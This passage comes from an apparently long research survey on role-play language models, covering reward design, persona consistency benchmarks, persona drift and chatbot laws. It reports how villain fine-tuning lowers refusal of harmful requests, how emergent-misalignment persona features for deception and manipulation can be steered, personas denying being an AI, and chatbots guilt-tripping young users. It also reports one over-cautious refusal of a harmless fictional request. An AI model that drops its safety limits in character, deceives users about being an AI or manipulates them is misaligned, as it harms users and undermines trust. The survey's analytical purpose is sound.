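| CRPO without the generic reply | 3.942 | 3.417 | 3.215 | 3.025 | 4.823 |

CRPO has the highest average, and removing the separate streams lowers performance more than removing either of the other parts. Without the separate streams, the model does no better than with plain GRPO. This is good evidence that how the program combines rewards matters, although the paper lists only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

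The evidence that separate streams protect style is weaker, because the replaced-behaviour score is slightly higher without them. The generic reply seems to help more here, since removing it lowers the score by 0.3. The full method barely improves on the untrained model's score of 3.692. The score for behaviour already in the profile rises much more, from 3.819 to 4.469. CRPO seems to make the model better at showing the behaviour a character already has than at adopting a new one.

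After training, scores for human-likeness, engagement and morality robustness are all slightly lower than the untrained model's. The drop in robustness amounts to about one more failed reply in a hundred, and does not necessarily mean that the content is less safe. Tang and colleagues write that CRPO substantially outperforms GRPO in believability, but it scores lower than GRPO in both human-likeness and engagement.

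The benefits are smaller for Llama-3.2-3B. CRPO averages 3.832, only slightly above Character-R1's 3.800, while engagement falls from 3.320 to 2.785. On SocialBench, the style score rises from 0.888 to 0.922 for Qwen3-8B but falls from 0.725 to 0.704 for Llama.

Llama's scores with ReMax, a general reinforcement learning method, may illustrate style collapse. The model gets a perfect 5.000 for morality robustness but only 2.035 for human-likeness and 2.200 for engagement. It may have learned to give inoffensive replies with no character.

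### Training one score at a time

Researchers can test whether two dimensions interfere by training each one alone and measuring both. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *MOA* with a version of Qwen3-8B that they had already fine-tuned on role-play. GPT-4o scored the model's replies for basic dialogue, persona knowledge and style.

| Rewards used | Language style (out of 5) | Range of knowledge (out of 1) | Instruction priority (out of 1) |
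|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Basic dialogue | 4.22 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Knowledge | 4.16 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Style | 4.48 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| All three, without MOA's coordination | 4.29 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| All three, with MOA's coordination | 4.40 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Language style falls by only 0.02 from the starting model under the knowledge reward, so the reward mostly fails to improve it, although Liao and colleagues conclude that it harms style substantially. The style reward has a much clearer side effect, cutting the instruction priority score from 0.88 to 0.35. No other reward was present, so competition between rewards can't explain the drop. Including the basic dialogue reward prevents it.

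Knowledge and style can still compete when a model trains on both. Long, structured answers tend to score well for knowledge but rarely suit a character's voice. Hester, for example, could raise her knowledge score by answering with a bulleted timetable. Part of this conflict comes from the judge. Liao and colleagues warn that it can give longer replies higher knowledge scores even when the extra facts are redundant. A judge that gave "Six. Twopence." full marks for knowledge would reduce the conflict without changing the training method.

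MOA coordinates the rewards in four steps:

1. The program fits a line to each reward's recent averages and predicts its next value.
2. It gives more weight to rewards that beat their predictions, and picks the one with the largest improvement as the pivot.
3. It finds the largest set of replies whose ranking on the pivot agrees with their ranking on the weighted total.
4. It ignores the other replies.

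If style is the pivot, a flat reply with excellent facts is a likely candidate for removal, because it ranks low on style but high overall. Training would then ignore the reply, which is milder than actively discouraging it, as CRPO does with Hester's reply A.

On PersonaGym, the fine-tuned model averaged 4.58 out of 5 before reinforcement learning and 4.34 after plain GRPO. Having the model reason in character and adding one GPT-4o reply to each group of 16 raised the average to 4.70, and MOA's coordination raised it to 4.75, so most of the gain over GRPO came from the reasoning and the GPT-4o replies. Coordination helped more on the RoleMRC benchmark, where it raised the average from 0.71 to 0.75. GPT-4o supplied both the rewards and the final scores, but using Claude as the judge gave consistent results.

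### Safety loss after role-play training

Training a model to play a character can also weaken its content boundary. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B, each on a different character, then sent them harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. The average refusal rate fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, while the role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3. Refusal rates reflect the content boundary itself, so unlike CharacterBench's morality scores, they need not penalize a model for playing a villain convincingly.

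How far the refusal rate fell depended heavily on the character. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of the requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The copies trained as harmless characters refused more often, at 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for Queen Catherine, but still less often than the original model.

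*The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of villain dialogue in the training data from 0% to 50%. As the share grew, scores for avoiding offensive and biased content fell, while scores for role knowledge and style rose. Preference training had a similar effect on Llama-3-8B, raising its role-play average from 0.593 to 0.614 and lowering its safety average from 0.550 to 0.475. In the OLMo models, by contrast, preference training made villains less faithful to their profiles. The two results are compatible because the effect of preference training depends on which replies the data marks as better.

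Role-play training does not always weaken safety. In *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's safety score on adversarial requests from 42.5 to 73.5, but the model's general abilities as an agent declined. The report attributes the safety gain to training data that taught the model to refuse high-risk dialogue. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning on mathematics, code and sentiment classification can also weaken safety, and treats the loss as a form of forgetting.

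Zhao and colleagues' remedy, SaRFT, identifies the training samples most likely to cause damage. For each reply in the training data, it calculates how much the character's profile raises the reply's probability, and how much the probability rises when the prompt also contains unsafe instructions. If the unsafe instructions produce the larger increase, SaRFT marks the sample as risky. The model still trains on every sample, but on the risky ones a penalty discourages it from departing from its original behaviour.

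In a test on ten characters, SaRFT raised Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench from 76.4% after ordinary fine-tuning to 92.5%, with no loss in role-play. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen samples gave a refusal rate of 87.3% and slightly worse role-play. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on some of the data, and the rest from choosing the right samples.

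### Finding the cause of interference

Interference can come from conflicting instructions, competing rewards or shared internal features. Each cause needs a different remedy, but a drop in one score is not enough to identify the cause.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | It appears without training, and disappears when the author removes one instruction | Rewrite the prompt, or give one instruction clear priority |
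| Competing rewards | It appears when a model trains on both rewards, because replies that raise one lower the other | Normalise the rewards separately, or ignore replies that fail on the dimension in training |
| Shared internal features | Training on one dimension alone changes another | Add examples that protect the other dimension, stay close to the original model on risky samples, or adjust the feature |

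Conflicting instructions can have a large effect even without training. When Zhao and colleagues put unsafe guidelines into Llama's system prompt, its refusal rate on another test set fell from 91.4% to 63.3%. Hester's profile would contain a similar conflict if her author wrote both "never asks questions" and "keep the user talking". Better rewards might teach the model to favour one of these lines, but deleting the wrong one is simpler and more predictable.

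Normalising competing rewards separately works as long as developers are willing to trade one dimension against another, but it is a poor way to enforce a content boundary. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, points out that when safety is one of five normalised rewards, an unsafe conversation that achieves its goal can still outrank a safe one that achieves less. In CRPO's terms, an excellent task score could offset a dangerous answer. A developer who wants a fixed limit should reject unsafe replies outright, whatever their other scores.

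The best evidence for shared features comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal states before and after such training and found features that correspond to misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless samples restored good behaviour.

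*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and the assistant's identity. Adjusting a single feature could cause an aligned model to give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model close to normal. Character-R1 lists sarcasm as a stance under Empathetic, so a developer who trains a sarcastic character might also affect Safety. However, the finding that harmful training strengthens sarcasm does not establish that training sarcasm causes harm.

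Their work also suggests that the form of the training data matters. Web documents about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but synthetic instruction-and-response pairs based on the same documents did. Role-play data usually consists of such exchanges, often written by models. Training on a novel about Freddy Krueger might therefore have different side effects from training on model-written chats with him.

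Shared features could also produce something like style collapse. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may blur the differences between the personas a model can play. If Hester and Cake started to sound alike for this reason, separating the task and style rewards would not address the problem.

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) uses the link between persona and safety as a remedy by training a safe role into the model's weights. This may protect the content boundary, but it could also make villains less immoral, and Yi and colleagues found that models already play villains badly.

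Freddy Krueger's low refusal rate shows how hard the causes can be to tell apart. The profile may conflict with the safety rules, training may have strengthened features that villains share with harmful behaviour, or the model may have forgotten some of its safety training. Zhao and colleagues measured refusals, which cannot distinguish these explanations. A researcher could first give the original model Freddy's profile without any training. If it already refused far fewer requests, the profile would be at least partly responsible. If refusals fell only after training, the researcher could train another copy on an equal amount of harmless Stephen Hawking dialogue to test for forgetting. The researcher could then weaken the villain-related features in Freddy's copy to see whether its refusals returned.

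## Measuring consistency one dimension at a time

To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to compare scores before and after a change, which requires a reliable score for each dimension. Reliable scores are hard to get for sparse dimensions. Hester Pell, for example, could chat for an hour without mentioning her fare.

### Questions that draw out a trait

In CharacterBench, Zhou and colleagues get around this by building each question for a sparse dimension around one piece of information, the target. Suppose Hester has told a user that her rope snapped in February. A test of her memory would work like this:

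1. A language model picks a fact or event from the conversation as the target, here the month the rope snapped.
2. It writes a question in the user's tone that calls for the target, such as "When did you say the rope went?" A filter removes questions that don't fit the conversation.
3. The model under test replies as Hester.
4. Two people score the reply. If they disagree, a third scores it and the three settle on a mark.
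5. The researchers train CharacterJudge on the scored replies.

For other dimensions, the target may come from the profile. Dense dimensions need no target. To test human-likeness and engagement, the researchers reuse the user's next message from the original conversation.

The result is 22,859 scored samples covering 3,956 characters, with about 11 turns of dialogue each. CharacterJudge is a version of Qwen2-7B that scores each reply ten times and keeps the most common score. Its scores have an average correlation with human scores of 0.68 in Chinese and 0.64 in English, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4 reached only 0.45 and 0.46, even with the targets in its prompt.

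These averages cover a wide range. In English, the judge's scores account for about 66% of the variation in people's scores for memory but only 28% for human-likeness and engagement, as measured by the squared correlation. The contrast is similar in Chinese, where the correlations are 0.80 for memory, 0.52 for human-likeness and 0.58 for engagement.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of the judge without the targets. The table shows its correlation with people's scores in Chinese and English.

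| Dimension | With targets | Without targets |
|---|---|---|
| Memory consistency | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.33 |
| Fact accuracy | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.52 / 0.39 |
| Emotional self-regulation | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.39 / 0.32 |
| Boundary consistency | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Human-likeness (never has a target) | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.48 |

A judge given the target only has to compare the reply with "February", while a judge without it has to find the right line in the conversation, which is much of what the character has to do in the memory test. Ordinary chats have no targets, so a developer who ran the judge on them should expect agreement closer to 0.33 than to 0.81.

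There is stronger evidence for the benchmark's overall ranking of models. Ten people chatted with ten models and gave each an overall score. CharacterBench's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.73, compared with 0.38 for SocialBench and 0.21 for CharacterEval. But they didn't score the dimensions separately, so this doesn't show that each dimension's score is right.

Since Zhou and colleagues published these results in early 2025, other researchers have built tests that define consistency differently.

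### Working back from the reply to the persona

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, leave facts out of consistency and look only at behaviour. Their method, PRISM, considers three aspects of a reply: what it tries to do (task framing), how it treats the other person (interpersonal stance) and how it is worded (linguistic style). For each aspect, an evaluator model chooses among three descriptions. If the persona is highly agreeable, the descriptions for stance are roughly "warm and accommodating", "flat or mixed" and "blunt". The program reads the probability that the evaluator gives to the description matching the persona, then averages the three:

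score = (p_task + p_stance + p_style) / 3

If Hester gives the right sailing time in the voice of a polite assistant, the three probabilities might be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, for a score of 0.3. A judge giving one overall mark might score the reply higher because it is fluent and helpful.

One test item uses Pinocchio, whom the profile describes as innocent, naive and adventurous. The user says they have seen a deer and some birds, but nothing as exciting as a talking cricket. In the intended reply, Pinocchio says that deer and birds are magical in their own way and recommends seeing the magic in the everyday. One wrong reply calls watching wildlife "a serene experience", which is clearly the wrong voice. Another begins "Oh, my! A deer and birds, you say?" and sounds at least as naive as the intended reply.

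PRISM's hardest test pairs each correct match of persona and reply with near misses, such as a reply written for an extravert when the persona is agreeable. The table shows two ways of counting success.

| Evaluator | Correct match beats every near miss | Correct match beats a given near miss (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, one overall mark | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 with PRISM | 68.2% | 80.9% |
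| GPT-5.4, one overall mark after considering the three aspects | 46.6% | 79.1% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the first measure, on which Qwen2.5 with PRISM beats GPT-5.4 by 22 points. But that measure counts a tie as a failure, and marks from 1 to 5 often tie, whereas probabilities almost never do. When ties count half, the lead shrinks to 2 points. PRISM still improves Qwen's judgments, but some of the gain probably comes from using probabilities, which give a finer scale. Reading the evaluator's probabilities for a single overall question would show how much of the gain comes from that scale.

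The three aspects may also not be very separate. On the hardest test, each alone gives Qwen between 77% and 79% on the second measure, close to the 81% for all three together. For Llama, style alone does as well as the combination, and it does better on the test that includes Pinocchio. If each aspect supplied different evidence, combining them should help more. The test items may be partly responsible, since a reply written for another personality is likely to differ in aim, stance and wording at once.

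People also labelled 450 replies on each aspect. In 63% of cases on the hardest test and 75% on the easiest, the aspect that PRISM scored lowest was one that people had marked as wrong. A reply can be wrong in several aspects, which makes a chance match more likely, so these figures are only modest evidence that PRISM can identify what went wrong.

### Scoring a whole scene

PersonaArena, which Shi and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether a persona stays consistent through a scene with other characters. In one scene, the persona is Kendall Williams, an anxious 23-year-old dancer who stands by a barber's chair, wondering whether to cut the long hair she was once proud of. Her friend Hayden encourages her, and Jordan, the barber, suggests doing it gradually. The environment model builds the scene from Kendall's profile to give her traits a reason to show, without anyone asking about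 her personality.

Judges then give eight scores: knowledge accuracy, behavioural accuracy, emotional expression, personality traits, immersion, behavioural coherence, adaptability and interaction richness. GPT-5.1 has the highest average, at 3.96 out of 5, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 3.95. The definitions of several scores overlap. If Kendall cheerfully demanded a shaved head, she could lose marks for behavioural accuracy (acting according to her traits), personality traits (keeping them stable) and immersion (staying in character). A researcher might then look for three separate problems when a single one had lowered all three scores.

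The combined judges' overall scores correlate with people's at 0.68, but their scores for behavioural coherence correlate at only 0.42. One member of the panel, Qwen3-32B, agrees with people more closely than the whole panel does on four of the eight scores, including behavioural coherence, where its correlation is 0.54. This contradicts Shi and colleagues' claim that the panel agrees with people more closely than single judges do on all eight.

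Judges also differ in generosity. In a small comparison of four models, the average scores DeepSeek-R1 gave ranged only from 4.46 to 4.50, while Qwen3-32B's ranged from 3.33 to 3.92. A score difference caused by switching judges between measurements could therefore be mistaken for a change in the character. *AdaMARP* also includes a benchmark that scores complete simulated stories, with character consistency as one of several items.

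### How deeply a model adopts a persona

In *Personascope* (June 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues separate a model's stated identity from what it will do. They use 30 test items to calculate two main scores, each from 0 to 1. Depth measures how fully the model speaks as the persona and whether it continues to do so under pressure. Value drift measures how far the persona moves the model's behaviour towards harm.

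In one item for depth, the user asks the model to step out of any character it may have been playing and say who it really is. A model playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, passes by answering "I am Lord Voldemort". GPT-4.1 got very different scores depending on how it received the persona:

| Source of the persona | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
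| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt that also tells the model to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt consisting only of "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

All of these versions earned part of their depth score by claiming to be Voldemort, so only asking for a name would have missed most of the differences between them. The last two rows also suggest that identity and values can be controlled somewhat separately, since leaving out the instruction to answer in character barely weakens the identity but removes most of the value drift.

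No version of any persona combined low depth with high drift, so the two scores are not fully independent. Value drift covers only harmful changes. A model playing Marie Curie reached high depth with almost no drift, but it would have scored the same if the persona had made it more devoted to science.

The wording of the questions affected the scores more than the choice of judge did. When Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones, a score for how often Voldemort explained away his modern knowledge fell from 0.94 to 0.55. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4.1 changed depth by at most 0.01 and value drift by at most 0.06.

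### Whether a judge can isolate one quality

People who like one thing about a performance tend to rate other parts of it higher too, which psychologists call the halo effect. A judge model that gives Hester's voice a high score might likewise overrate her knowledge. One simple precaution is to request each score separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests. But the judge still reads the whole reply each time, so separate requests don't rule out the effect.

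The halo effect is hard to measure because good qualities often occur together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines it in essay marking, where a strong writer may deserve high marks for both organisation and grammar. In one comparison, judge models showed more halo than a group of careful human markers. In another, on different essays, no judge model showed more halo than the worse of two human markers. Halo estimates for the same human markers also rose from 0–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the researchers calibrated the markers together with the models. Halo estimates therefore mean little outside the study that produced them.

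For role-play, a more direct check would keep the facts fixed and change only the manner. For example, "Six. Twopence." and "It leaves at six, my dear, and it's only twopence" contain the same information. If a judge gives them different marks for knowledge, the difference is the judge's error. Researchers would need to run this check with the exact scoring prompt they plan to use, because *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even labelling the marks with Roman numerals changed how well judges agreed with the reference scores.

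### Averages and opposite goals

Scoring answers by fixed rules avoids relying on the judge's opinions. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) uses single questions that a program can mark. The program checks each answer for an expected emotion, a yes or no, or words that the character shouldn't know. In one item, a user asks Ilya Petrov, a Russian monk in 1125, who directed the film *Inception*, and GPT-4o, playing Petrov, names Christopher Nolan.

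| Model | Emotion | Decisions and morals | Staying in character | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 71.4% | 5.8% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.1% | 73.9% | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.3% | 29.6% | 48.1% | 39.3% |

GPT-4o has a higher average than the tiny Llama model, even though it fails the test of staying in character almost every time. The average also depends on El Boudouri and colleagues' arbitrary choice to give the three scores equal weight, when only 241 of the 9,018 questions test staying in character. If every question counted equally, GPT-4o would get about 65% and Gemini 67%, and staying in character would hardly affect either average.

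A score computed by rules can also measure more than one thing. Llama's 29.6% on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing, perhaps because the model often failed to give a clear yes or no. If so, the score partly measures whether the model follows the answer format.

Some scores can't sensibly be averaged because they reward opposite behaviour. CharacterBench's tests of replaced behaviour and of morality under an immoral profile conflict in this way. In Personascope, a model gets a higher depth score by denying that it is an AI when the user asks it to drop the act, but a developer with an honesty rule would count that answer as a failure. Reporting depth and honesty separately at least lets the developer decide which one matters.

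### Changing one field and rescoring everything

To measure interference directly, a researcher would change one field of a profile and rescore every dimension. For Hester, the test could work as follows:

1. Copy her profile and replace "blunt" with "gentle". Make another copy that says "curt", which should change almost nothing.
2. Decide in advance which other changes would be acceptable. Her author might welcome more kindness but not a different fare.
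3. Give all three versions the same questions, including some that draw out each sparse dimension, and collect several replies to each.
4. Score every reply on every dimension, one at a time, with the same judge.
5. Compare the effect of "gentle" with the effect of "curt".

The test should also start from a new or neutral conversation, so that the model has no blunt replies to imitate. Invented results might look like this:

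| Score out of 5 | Blunt | Curt | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleness | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Facts from the profile | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Kindness to the user | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Staying within the 1840s | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The setting works, and Hester's facts remain intact. Her kindness rises by far more than the change to "curt" can explain, so it is a real side effect, though perhaps a welcome one. The drop in the last row is harder to judge because a synonym alone moved that score by 0.2, so the researcher would need more replies before calling it interference. Individual conversations also matter, because an average can stay the same when half of them improve and half get worse.

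The full test uses 21 profiles for each character, counting the original, ten edits and ten synonyms. Even with one reply per question, asking five questions per dimension produces 1,050 replies and 10,500 scores per character.

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* comes closest to this design. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the goal in a character's profile. Giving moral characters an immoral goal lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's average in multi-turn scenes from 44.8 to 30.1, while giving immoral characters a moral goal raised it from 35.6 to 36.8. Contradictions within the profile can't fully explain the drop, since both edits create them. The published results for these edits are benchmark averages, so they don't show whether the characters' voice, memory or emotions changed.

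Another experiment in the same study measured several scores but changed more than one field. The researchers compared the model's predictions for the full profile with those for a copy without its immoral fields, then amplified the difference. For immoral characters played by Qwen3-8B, fidelity to the profile rose from 6.4 to 14.4, human-likeness rose from 8.6 to 11.4, and story quality barely changed. A separate safety model flagged 0.7% of these characters' lines, up from 0.3%. These results are good evidence that a setting can mainly affect its own dimension. They also suggest that the judge, GPT-4o, was not simply giving villains lower scores for being unpleasant.

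Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, change one attribute at a time on a much larger scale, but they measure choices between two answers instead of dialogue. They cover 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, and calculate how far each one shifts the model's preference:

shift = log(p_A / p_B) with one value − log(p_A / p_B) with the other

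If a bold persona chooses answer A 80% of the time and a cautious one 50%, the shift in log-odds is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.4. The researchers then modelled how training changes these shifts. For some models, the pattern predicted answers to new questions. But when they reworded the prompts, a pattern fitted to the old wording predicted less well than one fitted to the new wording. This happened in all six pairs of models they tested. A table of Hester's side effects might therefore need new measurements if the model or even the phrasing changes.

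Even a complete table would cover only the dimensions someone thought to include. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method of searching for others. It compares a model's replies before and after a change, on prompts unrelated to that change, and generates hypotheses about how they differ. After the researchers gave a model a persona that wanted a large following, the search detected the persona in 66% of the groups of unrelated prompts. A similar search might reveal that the gentle Hester had started agreeing with everything her passengers told her, which none of the four scores in the table would show.

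## Testing characters on deployed services

A before-and-after comparison is easiest when the researcher controls everything that changes, but an outside tester usually lacks that control on a commercial chat service. If Hester Pell says the fare is a penny, a tester who can't see her profile can't know whether the model ignored the profile or her author lowered the fare.

The operator may also replace the model or edit the system prompt without telling anyone. Neumann and colleagues describe how, within months, Anthropic changed the system prompt of its chatbot Claude from allowing some creative writing about sex and violence to prohibiting graphic examples entirely. Developers rarely publish systematic evaluations of how their system prompts affect behaviour.

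Sometimes a service changes operators. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and in December a buyer won its platform at auction, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. For adults, this should preserve the profile and the conversation, two of the inputs to every reply. But a character could still behave differently if the new owner used another model or system prompt.

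### Questioning a character from outside

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, test a persona using only its answers, so their method works even when the profile is hidden. They designed it for personas that stand in for human participants in research, and borrowed the idea from police interrogation. An interview has three stages:

1. A model asks ten basic questions, such as the persona's year of birth, occupation and number of children.
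2. It asks 40 follow-up questions, each based on earlier answers. Another model picks out claims about places and organisations, which the system checks on the web.
3. The first model repeats the ten basic questions.

The score for internal consistency combines the share of replies that give a real answer, a, with the share that don't contradict earlier replies, b:

internal consistency = 2ab / (a + b)

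This formula gives a low score if either share is low, so a persona can't score well by dodging questions. One model that its developers had fine-tuned for consistency avoided contradictions in 96% of replies but gave real answers in only 20%, so it scored 0.31.

External consistency uses the same formula to combine how often the persona makes checkable claims with how often web evidence doesn't refute them. Retest consistency is the share of basic questions that get the same answer twice.

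Kim and colleagues tested eight groups of ten personas, along with 63 people who answered as themselves. For Character.AI, they chose characters based on real public figures. The table also includes Nemotron, a set of detailed profiles that they ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenCharacter, a model fine-tuned for role-play.

| Group | Internal | External | Retest, same conversation | Retest, new conversation |
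|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | Not reported |
| Character.AI | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Nemotron | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The Character.AI characters repeated their earlier answers to fewer than half of the basic questions, although those answers were still in the conversation. They did little better in a new conversation, so the length of the interview can't fully explain the inconsistency. Their cards may not have included the facts, in which case the model had to invent them each time. Because the cards were hidden, the researchers couldn't tell whether this had happened or the model had ignored its profile.

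Character.AI's external consistency score is higher than people's, even though the web evidence refuted more of its characters' claims. The characters scored higher because they made checkable claims more often, in 66% of turns compared with 51% for people. The check leaves out claims about the speaker's own life, so a character based on a famous singer could get the singer's birthday wrong without lowering its score.

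In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues limited each interview to one topic, such as education. The internal consistency of the one Character.AI persona they tested fell from 0.75 to between 0.49 and 0.60, depending on the topic. The persona kept answering but contradicted details it had improvised earlier. In terms of the focus dimensions, it was good at Extension but couldn't support it with Memory.

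PICON covers only personas set in the real world, not fictional characters. It also does not test speaking style, personality or values, because people vary in these without contradicting themselves. It therefore mainly tests three of the ten focus dimensions: Knowledge, Extension and Memory.

A tester could still use the follow-up and repeated questions on Hester, because they need no web search. But the score for giving real answers could penalize her for staying in character, since "None of your concern" counts as evasion even though a blunt ferrywoman might say it.

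### A hundred rounds of conversation

Users of companion services may talk to the same character for months, so persona drift, the gradual loss of the assigned persona, has more time to develop. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift over conversations of more than 100 rounds. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character about its life or asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan.

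The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions after each cut. This let them measure the effect of conversation length without generating a new long conversation for every question. A judge model also scored the characters' replies during the conversations for knowledge, style and staying in character.

When users asked for practical help, all three scores had fallen significantly by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. The timing of the decline therefore depended more on what the user wanted from the character than on which score was measured, and the results don't show that any one dimension reliably weakens first.

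In the interviews, the separate test questions revealed problems earlier. Answers about a character's background and expertise had become significantly worse by the first check, about 11 rounds in. As is usual with sparse dimensions, a character can evidently seem fine in conversation while getting worse at questions the conversation hasn't raised.

As they drifted, the characters became more like the models' default assistant. Their personality scores moved towards those of a model with no persona, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. Even the longest conversations filled less than three quarters of the context window, so the drift was not caused by a lack of room for the profile. Every model drifted, though larger ones drifted less.

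Some of the practical questions were unfair to the characters. One was about the difference between programming in Python and in R, which Hester, who lives in the 1840s, could answer only by breaking character. Such questions could lower her scores throughout, but they don't easily explain a decline over time, because the researchers ran each conversation twice with the questions in different orders.

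One proposed cause of drift is that the profile gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes this hypothesis to Kenneth Li and colleagues, who in 2024 found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. In that experiment, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other, so the result may not carry over to conversations with people.

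If lost attention is the cause, repeating the profile should help. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of assistant personas in long coding sessions, reports that one reminder restored the original persona. But tests with placebo messages suggested that the reminder worked partly by resetting the model's tone, regardless of its persona content.

Drift may also depend on the topic. Lu and colleagues detected drift from the assistant persona most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and rarely in coding. Companion characters have many emotional conversations, so testing them only with small talk could miss the worst drift.

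### Persona failures and safety failures

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that as personas faded over the same long conversations, refusals of harmful requests generally rose towards the level of a model without a persona. At the start, models playing characters were more likely than ordinary assistants to answer such requests. For example, Gemma 3 answered a question about how to hurt someone as Lestat at the start, but refused it after 102 rounds of interview.

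The models also became too cautious in the interviews. As Mary Sibley, a witch from a television drama, Gemma 3 at first helped a user stage a fictional massacre for a TV show, but by round 102 it refused. The refusal broke character and was unhelpful, but it would not have hurt anyone.

If drift makes a character safer, preventing it could bring back the unsafe answers. A developer who regularly reminds the model of a villain's profile should repeat the safety tests after each reminder. The results also don't show that long conversations are safe in general. The users in this study chatted about harmless subjects before the test questions, but a real user might spend weeks becoming attached to a character or gradually push it towards dangerous content.

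The judge model agreed with a human rater on 98% of refusals. Its persona scores matched the rater's exactly only 64% of the time, but were usually within one point. The safety trend is therefore better supported than small differences in style or knowledge.

A chatbot can also fail on safety while staying fully in character. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor of a New York law described chatbots that act sad when young users abandon them. If a profile describes a clingy friend, this behaviour would get full marks for persona consistency. Conversely, a Character.AI character that changes its year of birth has broken its persona without putting the user in danger.

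### What operators measure

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how one team tests chat models that are already in use. For every model update, the team runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. It mainly measures how many users engage and how much they do so. If 42% of people with the new version chat on a given day and 40% of the others do, the lift, or relative increase, is 5%.

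The team also uses a judge model to measure how often replies violate users' instructions, and a fixed rule to count emojis. The instruction score may reveal that a character is ignoring its settings, but it doesn't show which dimension failed. The engagement measures could improve when a persona fails. For example, if an update made Hester chatty, users might stay longer even though her profile specifies that she never asks questions.

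Regulators are more interested in safety, especially for children. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced independent audits with self-reporting before the bill passed. A second law, signed in September 2026, brings independent audits back. Most of its requirements begin in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

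Under the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that allows child users must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. The assessment covers physical, financial, psychological and privacy harms, as well as discrimination, but not whether characters stay consistent. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, so an operator with millions of characters need not assess each one separately.

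Operators' audit reports to the attorney general are confidential, although the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits starting in 2028. Someone who wants to know whether a particular character has changed will still have to test it from outside.

### Rules that change one dimension for children

New York signed its own law in October 2026. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that it restricts 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors from January 2027. Many of the rules in both states apply to a single aspect of a character. The matches between rules and focus dimensions in this table are inferred.

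| Restriction for users under 18 | State | Closest focus dimension |
|---|---|---|
| No use of earlier conversations by default | California | Memory |
| No simulated emotions | New York | Emotion |
| No romantic interest in the user | California | Empathetic |
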